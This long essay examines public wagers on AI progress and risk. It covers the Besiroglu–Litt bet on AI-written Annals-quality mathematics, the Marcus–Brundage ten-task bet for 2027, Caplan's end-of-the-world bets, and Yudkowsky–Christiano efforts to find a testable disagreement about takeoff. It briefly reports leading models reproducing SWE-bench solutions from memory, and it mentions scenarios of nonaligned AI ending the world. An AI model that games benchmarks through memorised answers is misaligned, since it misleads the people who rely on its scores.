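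## The bet on research papers in mathematics

Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett had lost money betting against fast AI progress, but by March 2025 Besiroglu was betting on it. He bet against Daniel Litt, the University of Toronto mathematician who cautioned a few months later against reading too much into the Olympiad gold medals. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, an interview with Litt, traces the bet to a social media thread in which he mocked inflated claims about AI. In the discussion that followed, Litt said that AI models would probably be doing high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades. Besiroglu expected it sooner and proposed a bet on 2030.

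Neither man thought research mathematics was permanently beyond AI. Litt thought it quite likely that AI would help with a paper of the highest quality by 2030, but quite unlikely that it would produce one on its own.

### Three to one

Besiroglu risked $250 and Litt risked $750. Litt therefore broke even at

750 / (750 + 250) = 75%,

and should have offered these odds only if he thought AI had at least a 75% chance of failing. Besiroglu needed at least a 25% chance of success.

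That is only a minimum for Litt's confidence, which may have been much higher. The bet is also harder to interpret because Litt was the judge, and he later said that he meant to give Besiroglu the win if the situation was unclear. If Litt saw a 10% chance of a clear success and a 15% chance of an unclear one, he would expect to pay 25% of the time and break even.

Calculating a likelihood ratio requires the two men's actual probabilities, because different pairs of probabilities fit the same stakes. For example, if Besiroglu gave success a 30% chance and Litt gave it 20%, a success would favor Besiroglu by a factor of 1.5. If they gave it 60% and 5%, the factor would be 12.

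### Which papers would count

Besiroglu (2025) published the bet's terms as a Manifold question, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. Litt described the terms differently in a February 2026 essay, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, and gave a third version in an interview with Be Giant that August. The *Annals of Mathematics* is one of the field's top journals and, by one Manifold trader's count, publishes around 40 papers a year.

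| Term | Besiroglu, March 2025 | Litt, February 2026 | Litt, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Number theory | None named | Number theory |
| Standard | *Annals* papers of 2025 | The best few papers of 2025 | *Annals* papers of 2025 |
| Cost per paper | Up to $100,000 of computing | Comparable to human experts | Not mentioned |
| Human help | No detailed mathematical guidance | None | None |
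| Judge | Litt | Litt | Litt |

The two descriptions of cost nearly agree. Litt explained on Manifold that $100,000 was a rough estimate of the cost of having a top mathematician write an *Annals* paper. Taken literally, "the best few papers" is a stricter standard than the *Annals*. But a result from May 2026 shows that the missing subject makes the biggest difference.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly the same distance apart. Nine dots, for example, form eight such pairs in a row and twelve in a three-by-three grid, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on square grids were essentially the best possible. OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* announced that an internal model had found an infinite family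 of better ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the work to the *Annals*, he would have recommended accepting it "without any hesitation".

This proof could count in Besiroglu's favor under Litt's February wording, but not under Besiroglu's own wording, because the problem belongs to discrete geometry. A bettor could still argue that the theorem belongs to number theory as well, because its proof draws on that field. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces crucial ideas in the proof to Ellenberg and Venkatesh and to Golod and Shafarevich, whose work is well known in number theory.

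One paper would not have been enough anyway, because Litt told traders that the bet was about a capability and AI would have to be able to repeat the feat. He allowed an exception for something as big as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He also said that the bet stood in for the larger question of whether the best models had an absolute advantage over top mathematicians in research.

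The requirement to repeat the feat left the budget unclear. One trader asked whether thousands of AIs could each spend $100,000 as long as more than one succeeded, or whether the average cost of a successful paper had to stay under $100,000. Another trader assumed the limit applied to the average, but suggested checking with Besiroglu. If one attempt in 500 worked, the AIs could spend $50 million per success under the more generous reading.

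### Litt's reasons for doubt

After making the bet, Litt explained his doubts more fully in the July 2025 comment that Willison reprints. Besides the need for long-term planning and the lack of training data, he named long context, consistency and unclear rewards as likely obstacles. Rewards are a problem because companies train models partly by rewarding correct answers, and it is much harder to score whether a research question was worth asking than to mark a contest problem right or wrong. Litt thought the same obstacles kept AI from doing many other jobs, but he acknowledged that companies might soon overcome them or already have.

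Litt gave more detail in an interview with Epoch AI, which the newsletter writer Alberto (2026) dates to January 2026. He thought the open problems that AI had solved were about as hard as easier or mid-level Olympiad problems. He found the models "just not that good" in his own fields, algebraic geometry and number theory. When asked for a proof in algebraic geometry, a model mostly looked for the statement in the literature and added a step or two.

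Litt considered time the biggest obstacle, because no model could do a task that takes a person six months. He said he would not be surprised to see high-quality mathematics from models once they could manage software projects of that length. Epoch AI's Greg Burnham pointed out that Litt had also said the models lacked good ideas, which more time might not fix. Litt agreed that the two statements were in tension. He said that a new technique might just be a hundred existing things put together, and that months of thinking were at least part of what it took to find one.

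One trader on Manifold was more pessimistic and put Besiroglu's chances in the single digits, because they thought models would need "a completely different approach" to write 25 pages of unfamiliar mathematics without a mistake. This is a version of the theory that AI needs a new design. Litt mostly doubted the speed of progress, so he could lose the bet without changing his mind about whether AI would eventually succeed.

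### From February to August 2026

Soon after the Epoch AI interview, Litt changed his mind and wrote in a February essay that he now expected to lose the bet. The results of First Proof, a test of AI on ten questions from mathematicians' own research, inspired the essay. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that AI seems to have solved as many as eight of the ten at least partially. Litt said this was better than he had expected.

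In the essay, he admitted that he had misjudged the models that already existed, though he thought this had affected the tone of his comments more than their content. He still doubted that a model, or he himself, could invent something like the scheme, a basic concept of modern algebraic geometry. If he considered the odds he had offered Besiroglu fair or favorable to himself, his estimated probability of losing had risen from at most 25% to more than 50% before any AI had written a qualifying paper. That increase multiplies the odds of his losing by at least three, a change of about 1.6 bits or more.

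He did not concede after the unit-distance proof in May, although *An OpenAI model has disproven a central conjecture in discrete geometry* quotes him as calling it the first autonomous AI result that he found "exciting in itself". Several more AI results followed in July. Alberto recounts that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks, in one hour, though a user had told it to spend at least eight. Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's Fable model had disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. That conjecture comes from algebraic geometry, a field in which Litt had found the models very weak in January.

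On August 1, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results from an unreleased version of its Astra model. Each solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem. Litt called them "a big deal" and conceded within days. Be Giant reports that these results and other developments changed his mind about the pace of progress.

Litt paid even though, by his own account, AI had not yet met the terms. "It still has not happened," he told Be Giant, "but I expect it will happen very soon." Barnett had also conceded early because of what he expected to happen. OpenAI's ten results covered fields from group theory to quantum complexity, but its list of fields did not include number theory. People at OpenAI had prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, so the manuscripts were not purely the model's work.

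The budget was the easiest condition to meet. OpenAI estimated that the computing needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000, a fiftieth of the $100,000 the bet allowed for a single paper. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, points out that this estimate excludes failed attempts and the cost of developing the model. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success. But if every attempt cost $200, the model could fail 499 times for each success and the average cost per paper would still be within the limit.

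Some evidence also suggested that AI could do this again. Alpöge gave the same ten problems to Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five of them within a day. This is a little less impressive than it looks, because he already knew that an AI could solve these problems. That information would be very valuable to a mathematician choosing among hundreds of open questions.

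### One expert's opinion

Be Giant notes that the *Annals* had not accepted any AI-generated paper when Litt conceded, but the terms only required Litt to think that the papers were good enough. His judgment suited the bet much better than a benchmark score would have, because he and Besiroglu disagreed about whether AI could do research that mathematicians value, which no answer key measures. They also compared AI's work with papers from 2025, so that the standard would not rise if AI improved everybody's papers before the deadline.

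The bet had an obvious weakness in that its standard was one bettor's opinion. Bryan Caplan also judges his own bet, but readers can check his published key and marks. A reader who thought Litt had undervalued a paper would have had nothing similar to check. Litt himself told Epoch AI that people often judge a problem's difficulty by looking at the finished proof. He imagined somebody saying of a model's proof, "Well, that wasn't that hard," and "I just pressed a button." Judging difficulty this way, he said, leads people to raise the standard when the proof came from a model.

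Even a fair judge would have to decide how much a proof should explain. The Decoder quotes an expert who thought a little less of the unit-distance result once he knew that the model had refuted the conjecture instead of proving it, and less again after looking at how the counterexample worked. Mowshowitz reprints a response from Henry Yuen, who had worked for years on one of the problems Astra solved. Yuen thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon but would still not know why anyone would have tried this approach. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* describes a September 2026 letter in which twenty-five leading mathematicians called solving problems only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. A judge who agreed with them could reject a paper even after accepting that its proof was correct and important.

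The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 would have been a very hard case to judge. Litt had said that this problem could settle the bet by itself if AI solved it autonomously, but Alpöge found the proof with Claude. In his announcement, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes choosing which two ideas to combine and guiding Claude to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. That sounds like more guidance than Besiroglu's terms allowed, even if Claude did most of the mathematics.

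It is also unclear whether the proof would have counted as a paper. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, but no conventional paper. Independent mathematicians verified the code with several programs. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, his attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The Fields medalist James Maynard said that the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understood it. A judge comparing it with ordinary *Annals* papers might still have had to rule against it because nobody could read it.

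Litt had conceded three months earlier, so he did not have to make this ruling. His concession is easy to trust because he decided the bet against himself when he could have kept waiting. But it does not show how strictly he would have judged an actual paper.

### Where Litt's doubts went wrong

Litt was clearly wrong about speed. He was also wrong to think that models would have to manage six-month projects before they could do research of this quality, since some of the results that led him to concede took a model only hours. He told Be Giant that the models had acquired some missing abilities more easily than he expected, and didn't need others because they were "so superhuman" in other ways. The results therefore don't show that a model can plan and carry out six months of research. They do remove most of the worry about consistency, at least for proofs of this length, because Astra also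 produced a computer-checkable version of each of its ten arguments.

His point about unclear rewards held up better. The July and August results answered questions that mathematicians had already asked, and other people or computers could check the answers. Noam Brown said Astra was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures. In August, Litt similarly described the models' high-quality work as "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". He had assumed in 2025 that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but he now said this was "definitely not true".

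A trader on Manifold had made the same assumption. This trader calculated that AI could reproduce a year's worth of *Annals* papers for $4 million, at $100,000 each, so a win for Besiroglu would practically mean that runaway AI progress was under way. Somebody replied that one could also write an *Annals* paper by disproving a conjecture. Another trader expected a program to find a construction that people had thought impossible, and the unit-distance result a year later fit that description well. Besiroglu could therefore win well before AI had an absolute advantage over top mathematicians. The larger question of AI's advantage over them was still open in August 2026.

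The lack of training data still looked like a serious obstacle in number theory when Litt conceded, but that soon changed. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that in October OpenAI released more than 700 papers on hundreds of problems in number theory, algebraic geometry and other fields. They included an advance related to the Riemann hypothesis that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University thought would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal". OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, so that paper may well have cost more than the bet allowed. Some of the others probably cost far less, but an expert would have to read them to decide whether any were as good as the *Annals* papers of 2025.

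## The bet on ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage are betting on ten abilities, whereas Besiroglu and Litt bet on one. The ten range from following the plot of a film to making a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery. Four of them come from a challenge Marcus issued to Elon Musk in 2022.

### The challenge to Musk

At the end of May 2022, Musk predicted that AGI would arrive by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him a $100,000 bet on five tests, which Marcus had adapted from work with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Musk would win if AI could pass at least three of them in 2029:

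- watch a movie and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus argued that current AI does well in common situations, where it has plenty of data, and badly in rare ones, where people fall back on reasoning. He mentioned a "summoned" Tesla that had driven into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport. He wanted researchers to keep using deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, but he thought AGI would need many other tools and that seven years might not be enough to invent and combine them.

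Within hours the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's money, and others soon brought the total to $500,000. Musk did not reply. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) wrote in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* that he should take the bet if he believed what he said. His silence is weak evidence that he didn't, because the sum, which they called "chump change" for him, was too small to tempt him. In 2024 Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Marcus wrote in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor then offered to raise a new bet to $10 million. Musk did not take that one either.

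Musk may have passed up a good bet in 2022. The offer was at even money, according to Wadhwa in Dialogue Review's *My $100,000 bet for Elon Musk*. In January 2025, forecasters on a related question listed in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. Anyone who agreed with them would expect to gain $460,000 on average from an even-money bet of $500,000. But Marcus had already made the terms stricter in June 2024, when he added that a single system would have to pass all three tests.

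### Ten to one

Brundage agreed to a bet with Marcus in December 2024, two months after leaving OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they kept four of the five tests, dropped the kitchen test so that the result would not depend on robot hardware, and added six new ones. Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. He risks $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, and the loser pays his stake to a charity of the winner's choice.

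At these odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance that AI succeeds to break even, and Marcus needs only about a 9% chance that it falls short. In their note, Marcus and Brundage attribute the odds to Brundage's strong confidence and warn against concluding that Marcus expected to lose. Readers might easily draw that conclusion because people who get ten-to-one odds are usually betting on an unlikely outcome. Marcus's even-money offer to Musk is better evidence of his own confidence, since he needed at least a 50% chance of winning to break even, though that offer involved different tests and a later date.

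Each man also promised to donate his stake whoever wins, so the bet only decides which charities receive the $22,000. This doesn't change the break-even points, because a win still redirects $2,000 to Brundage's charity and a loss redirects $20,000 away from it. But if Brundage thinks Marcus's charity is nearly as good as his own, he loses very little by being wrong, and the odds are weaker evidence of his confidence.

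### The tasks in late 2026

| Task | Shown by late 2026 | Left for the judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including when to laugh | No known test on these terms | How to mark ambiguous scenes |
| 2. Follow a new novel | Perhaps achieved by the end of 2025 | How many mistakes to allow |
| 3. Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality | No known test on these terms | Which errors are "obvious" |
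| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours | High scores by OpenAI's Astra models on unfamiliar puzzles | Whether the puzzles are enough like video games |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | No known test on these terms | Whether a brief is persuasive |
| 6. Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | High scores on flawed tests of shorter work | Which program, and how to look for bugs |
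| 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and nonfiction | No known example | Literary merit |
| 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | No known example | Literary merit |
| 9. Make Nobel-caliber discoveries | Major mathematical proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic models | Whether mathematics counts |
| 10. Convert arbitrary proofs into checkable form | Formal versions of several major new proofs | Which papers to use |

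The proof task has the clearest test, because a computer program checks the answer. After Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original wording and discussed it with Davis, the bettors settled on twenty papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which the AI must convert correctly. An AI that is right 95% of the time would pass only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and it would need to be right almost 97% of the time for an even chance. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to formalize its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Anthropic's Claude also helped produce the checkable version of the Riemann proof. These proofs are much harder than most published ones, but the companies chose them, whereas the judges would choose the twenty papers.

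For the game task, the nearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, in which a program has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal without instructions. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Mowshowitz quoted figures showing that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% and 100% by November. The bet allows some tailoring to a task, so the higher scores probably count. But Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) notes that these environments are deterministic and have closed goals, whereas many video games are less predictable and have less clearly defined goals.

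The code task is less objective than it sounds, because testing can reveal bugs but can't show that none are left. One reader of the announcement pointed out that 10,000 lines could be a simple website or part of an operating system. Existing benchmarks don't help much. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* reports that OpenAI stopped publishing scores on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, in February 2026. The company's audit had found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems it examined, and leading models could reproduce some of the original solutions from memory. About 30% of the problems in the recommended replacement were also broken.

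Judges can look up every case a legal brief cites, but they have no similar way to check whether the brief is persuasive. A reader complained that the terms don't specify how often an AI must succeed, so one good brief out of many might be enough. Marcus had made the same objection to Alexander's bet, which counted the best of ten images. The terms of this bet require reliability for novels and code, but not for briefs or obituaries.

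Even the film task could divide a panel of judges. In the comments, somebody asked how an AI should answer when viewers disagree about whether the killer in *No Country for Old Men* murders the hero's wife. Marcus said that as a judge he would accept "hard to say" with considerations on each side. Another reader thought the answer was obvious, because the killer checks the soles of his shoes as he leaves the house, presumably for blood. That reader thought an AI that missed this was certainly not AGI.

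Judging books and screenplays depends almost entirely on taste. In September, Gasda (2026) listed odd mixed metaphors among the signs by which editors recognize AI prose, and a month later Mowshowitz's *AI #190* still reported that AI writing "needs work". One of Marcus's readers suggested mixing AI texts with prizewinning human ones and asking judges to pick out the AI's. This would prevent the judges from marking a book down because a machine wrote it. But a novel can pass as human-written without being good, so the judges should also rank the books.

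Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, so the panel would have to decide whether a theorem can be a "Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery, and whether solving a famous problem shifts a paradigm. Litt would probably doubt that it does, since he distinguished solving problems from inventing concepts such as the scheme. The task also allows only "little or no human involvement". OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a better candidate on this point than the Riemann proof, for which Levent Alpöge chose the ideas that Claude combined.

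### What the panel can decide

Marcus and Brundage will choose the judges by mutual agreement, but the terms don't specify how many there will be or what happens if they disagree. The judges can consult anybody and take months. They decide whether each task was feasible by the deadline at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if no company has tried it. This rule protects Brundage from the problem with APPS, the programming benchmark on which companies seem to have stopped publishing results. But the rule would be very hard to apply to literature, because the judges would have to read a Pulitzer-caliber novel written by an AI to know that one was feasible.

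The panel must also decide how many systems can be used for the ten tasks. The terms rule out "10 completely separate systems" but do not require a single system. As the AGI Society points out, a more capable internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof and Astra only formalized it. A strict judge might say that neither model had shown both abilities, while a lenient one might treat them as one system because the same company made both and could presumably use the stronger model for both tasks.

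### Seven or eight

The bettors say that four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two require experts and four push the limits of the most proficient humans. An ordinary adult would therefore score about four, and several readers complained that the list demands much more than general intelligence. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* also objects that several tasks look more like superintelligence. Marcus and Brundage can reply that they called eight successes strong evidence of generality and never said that AGI required them. But that also means a score below eight is not much evidence against AGI.

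Brundage's side is difficult mainly because of the three prize-level tasks. If AI fails all three, it can score at most seven. Suppose it has a 95% chance on each of the other seven tasks, and that all the results are independent:

| Chance of success on each prize-level task | Chance of at least eight successes |
|---|---|
| 20% | 37% |
| 50% | 74% |
| 73% | 91% |

Even if success on every other task were nearly certain, Brundage would need about a 73% chance on each prize-level task to break even. Correlation between the tasks would change these figures, as it did for Barnett's milestones. Brundage's position makes more sense given his broader forecast, quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, of "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027.

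Marcus thinks deep learning alone will not give AI reliable understanding and reasoning, and in a 2025 lecture quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) he called language models "deeply flawed imitators". The prize-level tasks are a poor test of this theory, because most people who understand films could never write an Oscar-caliber one. The other seven tasks test it directly, because they require a program to follow a story, learn a game, avoid inventing facts and get long chains of logic right.

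If AI succeeded at those seven tasks but failed at all three prize tasks, Marcus would win the bet, but the result would be strong evidence against his theory. He would lose if AI succeeded at the prize tasks and five of the others, but it could still invent legal cases and write buggy code, in which case he would still be right that it is unreliable.

The payout also exaggerates the difference between seven and eight successes. Suppose one theory gives AI an 80% chance on each task, a rival gives it 50%, and the results are again independent. Eight successes would favor the more optimistic theory by about 6.9 to 1. Seven would still favor it by about 1.7 to 1, but Brundage would lose the bet.

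Neither score would settle whether scale is enough, because the terms allow any kind of AI. A language model that checks its work with a proof checker combines deep learning with a very different kind of tool, one that Marcus has argued since at least 2018 that AI needs. If such a system succeeded, he could reasonably claim some credit, while a believer in scale could attribute the success mostly to the larger model.

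### The forecasts so far

*25 AI Predictions for 2025* (Marcus, 2025) predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. *2025 in AI predictions* judged this correct, though it allowed that AI could perhaps pass the reading task. On September 6, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, three days after OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra. Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definition, and estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria. His estimate seems a little strict, since a lenient judge could plausibly accept the tasks involving novels, games and proofs. Brundage does not seem to have commented publicly on the bet in 2026.

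On Metaculus, 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning in January 2025, and by November *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* showed 14.5%. Both are far below the 91% he needs to break even. The November forecast came before the Astra models and the major mathematical proofs of 2026. But those proofs bear on only two of the ten tasks, and even if the judges gave him both, Brundage would need six of the other eight.

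## Bets about AI catastrophe and safety

A charity will get the money from the bet between Marcus and Brundage, whoever wins. Someone who bets that AI will kill everybody can never collect, because if the prediction is right, nobody will be left to pay or be paid. The public record of such bets can therefore only contain wins for the optimists.

People who disagree about AI safety can try to bet on something that would happen before any catastrophe, but their theories may make the same predictions up to that point. Someone who thinks advanced AI will escape human control and someone who thinks it will keep following instructions can both expect higher exam scores, bigger data centers and some embarrassing accidents in the meantime.

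### Paying the pessimist first

*Betting on bad futures* credits the economist Garett Jones with a simple solution to the payment problem, which he proposed in 2012. The optimist pays at the start, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum if the world survives. Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017.

Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned" AI (roughly, AI that no human controls and that does not share human values) has ended the world before January 1, 2030. The world has not ended if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. Caplan would also win if somebody deliberately used an AI under their control to destroy the world. Neither man can argue that we live in a simulation, or that an AI has already taken over and is hiding it.

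How likely must Yudkowsky think the end of the world is to break even? The answer depends on the interest rate, because he gets his money thirteen years before he has to repay it. Let r be the yearly interest rate after inflation, and p the probability that AI ends the world in time. A certain payment of $200 in 2030 is worth 200/(1 + r)¹³ dollars in 2017, and Yudkowsky has to make it with probability 1 − p. He breaks even when

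(1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)¹³ = 100, or p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

| Real interest rate | Value in 2017 of $200 paid in 2030 | Break-even probability of the end of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 | 50% |
| 3% | $136 | 27% |
| 5% | $106 | 6% |
| 5.5% | $100 | 0% |

Someone who puts the chance of doom at 10% should take Yudkowsky's side if the real interest rate is 5% and refuse it if the rate is 3%. At 5.5%, even someone who sees no danger could take it. Caplan called the bet primarily one on real interest rates staying below 5.5%, since above that rate he could double his money without the bet.

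Even the 27% figure assumes that Yudkowsky had no better way to borrow. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since the end of the world would cancel his mortgage too. If a bank had lent Yudkowsky $100 at 3%, he would have owed about $147 in 2030 if the world survived and nothing if it didn't. That loan would have been better for him than Caplan's bet at any probability of doom. We can't infer Caplan's own estimate of that probability from his acceptance either, because his other investments would also be worthless after an apocalypse. He said he would have taken the same odds on the world ending from any cause.

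Other readers pointed out that the bettors might forget the debt, or that Yudkowsky might be unable to pay it. If he saw a 10% chance of never repaying for a reason like these, his break-even probability at 3% interest would fall from 27% to 18%.

Yudkowsky warned readers not to treat the bet as a strong statement of his beliefs. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning his. So he asked to bet Caplan that AI would destroy the world, half-jokingly hoping that Caplan would win again and the world would survive. The terms required Caplan to say in the announcement that Yudkowsky wanted to lose.

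Interest rates matter less in Caplan's second end-of-the-world bet, made in 2026. Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn owes him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until January 1, 2030. With less than four years to run, the break-even probability is about 44% at 3% interest and 40% at 5%. Colbourn could probably still have found a cheaper loan, so he may have wanted to make a public statement more than he wanted the $250.

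Caplan adds that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom, but someone who gives it a 20% chance would, by their own estimate, probably have to repay the debt.

An older bet is a better test of Yudkowsky's main theory because it concerns what a nonaligned superintelligent AI would do, whereas Caplan's bets mostly concern whether one arrives by 2030. A commenter on Caplan's announcement, who writes as "entirelyuseless", reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in exchange for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates such an AI and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if this has a 1% chance of happening. A judge would still have to decide whether an AI counted as superintelligent and nonaligned.

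No public bet on a safety outcome seems to have been settled by December 2026. In another of Colbourn's bets, an opponent who puts the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million donated €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group Colbourn supports. Colbourn or his heirs must pay if any of them are alive at the end of 2027. Caplan's $5,000 bet with Holden Karnofsky runs until the end of 2044, but it covers dramatic economic change in either direction, so Karnofsky could win if AI made the world rich.

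### Looking for an earlier disagreement

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano tried hard to find a bet that would pay out well before any catastrophe, and their Olympiad wager was one of the few results. In a 2021 conversation with both men about why this was so difficult, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, reminded Yudkowsky that Christiano had offered to bet on any quantity he liked. Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano each thought their own theory fitted the present world very well. He imagined pointing to some trend, hearing Christiano agree to bet on it, and protesting, "No that is MY trend".

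Cotra suggested choosing a set of benchmarks and betting on how many would rise faster than their past trends over two or three years. Yudkowsky liked the idea in principle but expected most individual benchmarks to stay on trend, because developers work towards whatever people measure. He thought people's impressions of a program's intelligence would be harder to game, but they would also be much harder to bet on.

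Yudkowsky and Christiano each named events that would make them take the other's view more seriously. Yudkowsky's included a company spending $10 trillion to train a single model, or fairly good programmers ordinarily earning $20 million a year. Christiano said he would be surprised if AI could run a factory that builds factories, or fully replace programmers, but had little economic effect or attracted little investment. Christiano later wrote, however, that he didn't expect anyone to spend $10 trillion on a model before humanity had faced the dangers of AI, or many programmers ever to earn even $10 million.

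They came closer to a bet on the value of clever ideas. Christiano said he would be surprised if a single innovation helped more than quadrupling computing power. He accepted that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, had beaten that standard in machine translation, by a factor of about 10 for English to French and 100 for English to German. He expected such large gains to become rarer as more people worked on a problem, while Yudkowsky expected more of them. They disagreed about the near future, but they could not bet on it without deciding which measures were well enough established and how little work an "innovation" could take. For instance, if one of a hundred startups finds the idea, they would need to decide whether to count the effort of the other ninety-nine.

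They also discussed whether a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world economy was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Christiano gave this a one-in-three chance and guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90%. Yudkowsky replied that he was mostly confident that such growth would not come before the end of the world. He wasn't sure the proof had even a 50% chance of coming first, and he wanted to know how likely 7% growth was without AI before he would bet at 80%. If he had settled on 80%, a proof before the growth would have earned him

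log₂(0.80 / 0.33) ≈ 1.3 bits,

slightly more than he stood to gain from an Olympiad gold medal. But the two men never agreed on terms, and Christiano decided later in the conversation that an early proof would not surprise him much.

Christiano made his most concrete offer in 2022, in the comments under his Olympiad post. He gave a more than 25% chance that there would be four consecutive years before 2045 in which automation drove real economic growth above 10% a year. The economy would then grow by at least 46% in total, which is the kind of warning he expects from a smooth takeoff. Yudkowsky would win once the end of the world looked too close for four such years to happen first, for example if growth jumped from under 10% one year to 50% the next. Christiano acknowledged that the bet was flawed, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end, and would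 then collect just beforehand, on rather arbitrary conditions.

Suppose Yudkowsky had given those four years of growth a 5% chance. If they happened, the evidence would favor Christiano by 5 to 1. If they hadn't happened by 2045, it would favor Yudkowsky by only 0.95/0.75, or about 1.3 to 1, and the fact that everyone was still alive would count against his expectation of catastrophe.

The search for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely had failed too, because none of the clean disagreements would resolve "before the end of days". A critic could see this as a defect in Yudkowsky's theory, since someone who repeatedly says that reality surprises people like Christiano should be able to name a few of the coming surprises. Christiano said he had offered to bet on anything largely because Yudkowsky's claim about surprises frustrated him.

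Yudkowsky thought the difficulty came from the subject. In his view, people in 1900 could not have foreseen the Wright brothers' airplane by studying the history of travel, because earlier machines didn't fly. A person who correctly expects a sudden event may have nothing unusual to predict about the years before it. Cotra answered that Christiano's theory was consistent with the Wright brothers' first flight, since airplanes changed the travel industry only after many more years of investment. Christiano expected the same of AI.

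Yudkowsky's reply is a good defense of the possibility of a sudden takeoff, but it doesn't support his claim that Christiano's way of thinking has a poor record. Christiano made roughly this distinction himself, saying it was "fine and symmetrical" if they agreed about everything observable and differed only about AGI. In that case, neither could use evidence from before AGI against the other.

### Twenty-two people look for a test

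A larger group tried the same thing in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The eleven participants who were skeptical of AI risk included nine superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and two experts in relevant fields. The other eleven were researchers concerned about AI, whom the organizers found partly through Open Philanthropy, the project's funder.

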